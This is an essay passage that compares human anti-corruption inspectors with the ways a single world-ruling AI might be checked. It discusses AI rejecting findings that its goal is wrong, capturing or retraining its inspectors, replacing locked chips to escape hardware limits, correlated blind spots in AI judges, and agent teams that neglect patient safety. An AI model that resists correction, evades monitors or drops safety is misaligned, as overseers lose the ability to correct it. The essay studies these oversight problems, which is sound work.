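Melanie Manion compared Hong Kong with mainland China in *Corruption by Design* (2004). In both places, people had come to expect corruption, so an honest official gained little by refusing bribes and a victim gained little by complaining. Manion argues that Hong Kong broke this pattern because its anti-corruption commission was separate from the police, punished people predictably, and taught the public to expect clean government. On the mainland, a party punishment could replace a trial, and enforcement came in bursts during campaigns.

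Hong Kong was also a single city with British-style courts and a freer press, so its commission's design cannot explain the whole difference. The mainland could not have copied London's authority over the governor, because nobody had comparable authority over the party leadership.

Guo's *Historical Evolvement and Future Reform of the China Communist Party Discipline Inspection* cites Transparency International's view that a successful anti-corruption agency must be able to investigate the highest leaders. By Guo's account, the party's inspectors were far from having that power. During the Cultural Revolution, 14 of the 15 leading members of the party's central supervision commission suffered serious persecution. In April 1969 a party congress abolished the supervision commissions at every level. No ally or outside power punished Mao for the persecution or the abolition, and the party went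 almost ten years without supervision commissions.

### What comparisons between countries cannot settle

Rulers choose their institutions, which makes it hard to tell whether the institutions restrain them. Suppose that 50 of 100 authoritarian rulers have powerful rivals, and that 60 percent of these rulers keep their promises to investors because they fear those rivals. Only 10 percent of the other 50 rulers keep theirs. Independent courts have no effect on whether rulers in either group keep their promises. But rulers with powerful rivals are more willing to create such courts, so 40 rulers in the first group have them and only 10 in the second do.

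| | States | Rulers who keep their promises |
|---|---|---|
| With independent courts | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Without independent courts | 50 | 10 (20%) |

These totals alone could mislead a researcher into concluding that courts more than double a ruler's honesty. Comparing rulers with equally strong rivals would avoid this mistake, but nobody can reliably measure how strong a dictator's rivals are, and the dictator may not know either.

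Rulers may also give power only to courts they already trust. *The Chief Justice as Political Agent*, by Trochev, Ellett and Sanchez Urribarri, draws on fieldwork in Africa, Latin America and former Soviet countries, and argues that governments tend to empower courts only when a loyal chief justice ties the judges to the ruling network.

Researchers can learn more from causes that rulers did not choose, such as how much oil their country has. *The Political Economy of Judicial Independence Under Authoritarianism* finds less independent courts in authoritarian states rich in fossil fuels, but no such pattern in democracies. This fits the idea that rulers who need investors less have less reason to tolerate independent judges. But oil also pays for soldiers and for buying off rivals, so it could weaken courts in several ways.

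The measure of judicial independence that Davis uses depends partly on whether judges can expect others to carry out their decisions. Because the score already includes obedience, a link between it and a ruler's fears cannot show whether he left the judges alone or obeyed them when they ruled against him.

Davis knows of no natural experiment that changed a ruler's risk of losing power without changing anything else. Private records can sometimes provide evidence instead, but few regimes have left any comparable to the Chilean junta's minutes.

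## What carries over to a single world-ruling AI

The rulers in the earlier sections all faced somebody outside their control, such as a foreign government or a company that could build its factory elsewhere, but a singleton would not. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the single agency at the top as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

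A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. None exists yet, so conclusions about how one would treat its own inspectors rest on analogy with human states. The only direct evidence about AI comes from experiments on language models, which power today's chatbots and don't govern anyone.

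### Why an AI ruler might want to be checked

An AI with final power could be wrong about the world, and nobody else would be able to correct it. It would probably also act through huge numbers of copies and lesser systems, some of which would malfunction. Inspecting those systems is a way to check subordinates, and nearly every ruler wants to do that.

Its goals might also drift as it learned or redesigned itself. The present version would count that as a loss, because a later version would spend the world's resources on something else. The AI therefore has good reason to bind that later version now, as in the insurance theory, with its future self in place of a hostile successor. But once its goals have drifted, the later version has no reason of its own to obey, so something else has to make it obey.

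### Which pressures disappear

Outside powers were one of the pressures that made human rulers obey unwelcome findings, but a singleton by definition faces none. Nobody could recall it the way London could recall Hong Kong's governor. Bostrom points out that it would also lack gentler outside influences. A badly run state may fall behind its competitors or lose its people to emigration, and its citizens can see that others live better. Even China's recovery from famine in 1961 drew on grain from abroad.

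The singleton also cannot lose office, because it can prevent any threat to its supremacy. It therefore does not need independent judges to protect it after a loss of power.

A singleton, as defined, could still contain many companies, and they might build less if they expected it to seize their factories. But investors could not move their money to another country, and an AI able to build its own factories would need them even less than an oil state does.

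Allies could not overthrow the singleton as a whole, but the "single agency" might have several parts. Chile's four commanders held final power jointly, and none could change the rules alone. An AI singleton could likewise consist of several systems that must all agree before the basic rules change. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve diversity within itself.

The Chilean commanders had separate armed forces before they formed a junta. A single AI would have to design a similar separation into the systems it built for itself, including separate computers and power supplies and safeguards to stop the systems from rewriting one another. Even then, the arrangement would not limit what the systems did when they all agreed, just as the junta's veto did not protect the people the junta killed.

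### How a goal could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work would make possible institutions that could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them competently for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and each generation reinterprets the founders' wishes. An AI does not age, and engineers can copy it exactly.

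The first requirement is to store the goals without damage. Suppose each stored digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in a year. If the institution keeps three copies and repairs them every year by majority vote, it loses the digit only when at least two copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 3 in a million. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100 million. Both figures assume that the copies fail independently, which would not be true if a single fire could destroy them all.

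Written goals also leave hard cases unresolved. The institution could store a whole mind that holds the goals, and start a fresh copy whenever it needed the goals interpreted. Working copies could examine one another and replace any that had diverged from the original.

The argument depends on engineers knowing how to build an AI that pursues the goals they give it. If they do, these methods would deal with drift far better than any human constitution has.

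### A stable goal can still be wrong

Comparing copies with an original cannot show that the original was right. Suppose the people who built the AI wanted everyone fed, but the goal they stored was to raise recorded grain output. Every copy matches the original, so the yearly inspections find no fault even as people go hungry. If one copy notices the problem and starts feeding people instead, the others will classify it as faulty and reset it. China's party inspectors did much the same in 1959, when they disciplined officials who reported starvation.

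The earlier distinction between officials who break a rule and a rule that is itself mistaken is not enough for an AI, because either its plan or its goal may be wrong, and these also need to be distinguished.

If the AI's goal really is to feed people and its plan is failing, it has reason to accept an inspector's finding without outside pressure, provided it believes the finding. Mao had a reason to resist criticism of the Great Leap Forward, because it came from powerful colleagues and admitting the error would have strengthened them. A world-ruling AI would have no such rivals, which removes one motive for punishing inspectors but also the main motives for obeying them. Nobody has tested whether a powerful AI would give up its plans so easily.

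A finding that the goal itself is wrong is much harder to act on. An AI that judges the finding by its present goal will normally reject it, because changing that goal would make it less likely to be achieved. The AI would change course only if its goal already allowed for correction, for example by referring to what the people the AI governs would choose, or if something physically stopped it.

### What AI inspectors might do better

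The Chinese judges who depended on county bonuses could lose income, and the secret police shot the Soviet inspector Paparde. An AI inspector might have no career or family to threaten, but a ruler could retrain it instead. Its independence would depend on who trains it, who runs its computers and who can switch it off, much as a human inspector's depends on who appoints and pays them. If the singleton does all of this, capturing the inspectors would be easier than it was in any Soviet province.

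AI systems can also leave much better records than human governments. Few governments have left anything like the Chilean junta's minutes. For *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a transcript of every AI agent in every experimental run. A transcript shows what a system wrote and did, but not necessarily everything that led to its decision.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers whether AI systems could understand one another well enough to trust each other's promises. If future systems resemble today's, they may remain as opaque as human brains, although more advanced ones might redesign themselves to be easier to understand. Another possibility is an arbitrator with far more computing power than the systems it judges. That solution suits a world of many AIs, but under a single ruling AI, an arbitrator much more capable than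 the ruler could rule in its place.

Hardware could make some promises harder to break. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sealing AI chips in tamper-proof cases, each with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could enforce rules, such as a limit on the computing used to train one model. Tampering with the case would erase the chip's secret keys and could disable it permanently. The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

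No such system is ready. Petrie and colleagues had rival states in mind, each of which would have to watch the supply chain closely enough to trust the chips. A single world-ruling AI would control the supply chain, so it could eventually replace the locked chips with unlocked ones.

The lock would then only delay the AI. If breaking a rule is worth 100 to the AI but replacing the chips takes ten years, that gain is worth only 35 today with the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier for a human ruler, but 99 with a factor of 0.999. A machine that expects to last for millions of years might well be that patient. The delay could still be useful if it gave some other check time to detect the drift and reverse it.

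### Two inspectors with the same blind spots

An honest inspector that nobody can threaten may still miss an error because it thinks like the ruler. A second inspector adds less if it thinks that way too.

Let p be the probability that each of two inspectors misses an error, and let r be the correlation between their misses. One way to picture r is that for a share r of errors the second inspector simply repeats the first one's result, and for the rest it judges independently. The probability that both miss is then

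r·p + (1 − r)·p² = p² + r·p·(1 − p)

The table uses inspectors that each miss one error in ten.

| Correlation r | Both miss the error | Second inspector catches an error the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.8, adding the second inspector reduces the share of missed errors only from 10 to 8.2 percent. Exact copies of one AI, given the same evidence, would be close to the bottom row.

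The formula does not extend simply to larger groups. Suppose there are four possible errors and three inspectors, each of whom misses two. If the first misses errors 1 and 2, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 and 4, all three miss error 1. If the third misses 2 and 3 instead, every error is caught by at least one inspector. In both cases any two inspectors share exactly one miss, so the correlation between each pair is zero. Measuring only the correlations between pairs can therefore fail to reveal errors that all the inspectors miss.

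### How alike today's models are

The correlation of 0.39 in the table was measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one.

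Kohli calculates how many independent voters would carry the same information:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

By the same formula, a panel of similar models could not exceed about 2.6 effective voters, however many models it had. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best single member 71.8 percent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlation. Human annotators amounted to 5.8 effective voters, so their errors overlapped much less. People also disagreed on some of the questions, so a few of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

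Larger panels did little better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) got only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes from 32 models on similar questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, which have clearer answers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 percent). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only about 2 percent. With just 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

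More capable models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) finds the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

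Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. The provincial chief auditors in China who went easy on their home cities showed a similar bias, but an AI judge can show it without favouritism. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

Repeated inspection has the same weakness. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated what happens when an answer must pass several AI checks in a row. In one example, half the answers are wrong at the start, each check misses 30 percent of errors, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7 percent of the accepted answers are still wrong, about 20 times as many as independent checks would leave. This is because the errors that pass the early checks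 are also the most likely to pass the later ones.

If no inspector of a given kind can detect certain errors, more inspections eventually stop improving reliability. Suppose half of a ruler's plans are bad and its inspectors can never recognise 5 percent of the bad ones. However many inspections it orders, at least about 4.8 percent of the plans that pass will be bad.

Han concludes that using different kinds of inspector helps more than adding more of the same. That could mean using another family of models or another source of evidence. For the grain inspector, it would mean weighing the crop instead of asking a colleague to reread the harvest report. Li and colleagues found that panels of five or seven models became slightly more accurate when one or two of the most accurate members were replaced with less accurate but less similar ones.

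These studies measured answers to test questions, and nobody has measured how far AI systems share errors about their own goals. A singleton that had trained every AI in the world would also struggle to find an inspector unlike itself. People might supply some of the missing variety if they understood enough of what it was doing to object.

### Teams that leave safety to somebody else

A ruler made of many copies also runs the risk that each copy will leave a problem for the others to deal with. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had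 to choose how much safety to give up.

Each team had one manager and eight programmers, who were each responsible for part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. Two other models had gaps of about 35 points, and the two least capable had gaps of 5 points or less. Ability did not predict the gap in general, though, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, when the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation.

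Members of the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, discover that it harmed patients, or fix the harm once they knew of it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between the two. For the news recommender, they consistently explained the gap with only one model. Another Claude model classified the behaviour from the transcripts, so anything it tends to miss could have affected the result.

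Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat or telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead who could change any part of the program. Lenin's planned inspectors could ask questions but had no power to suspend a decision. The comparison is only an analogy, but for these models a named agent with authority worked better than responsibility shared among equals. All five models came from one company, so others may behave differently.

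Adding the safety lead mostly brought a team back to what one agent would have done alone. If that agent's judgement were bad, a well-run team would reproduce it. In another task, writing business proposals, the researchers placed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, with authority over the whole team. With one of the older models, the proposals then scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. But the researchers' instructions gave the lead that authority, and a single world-ruling AI would have nobody above it to do the same.
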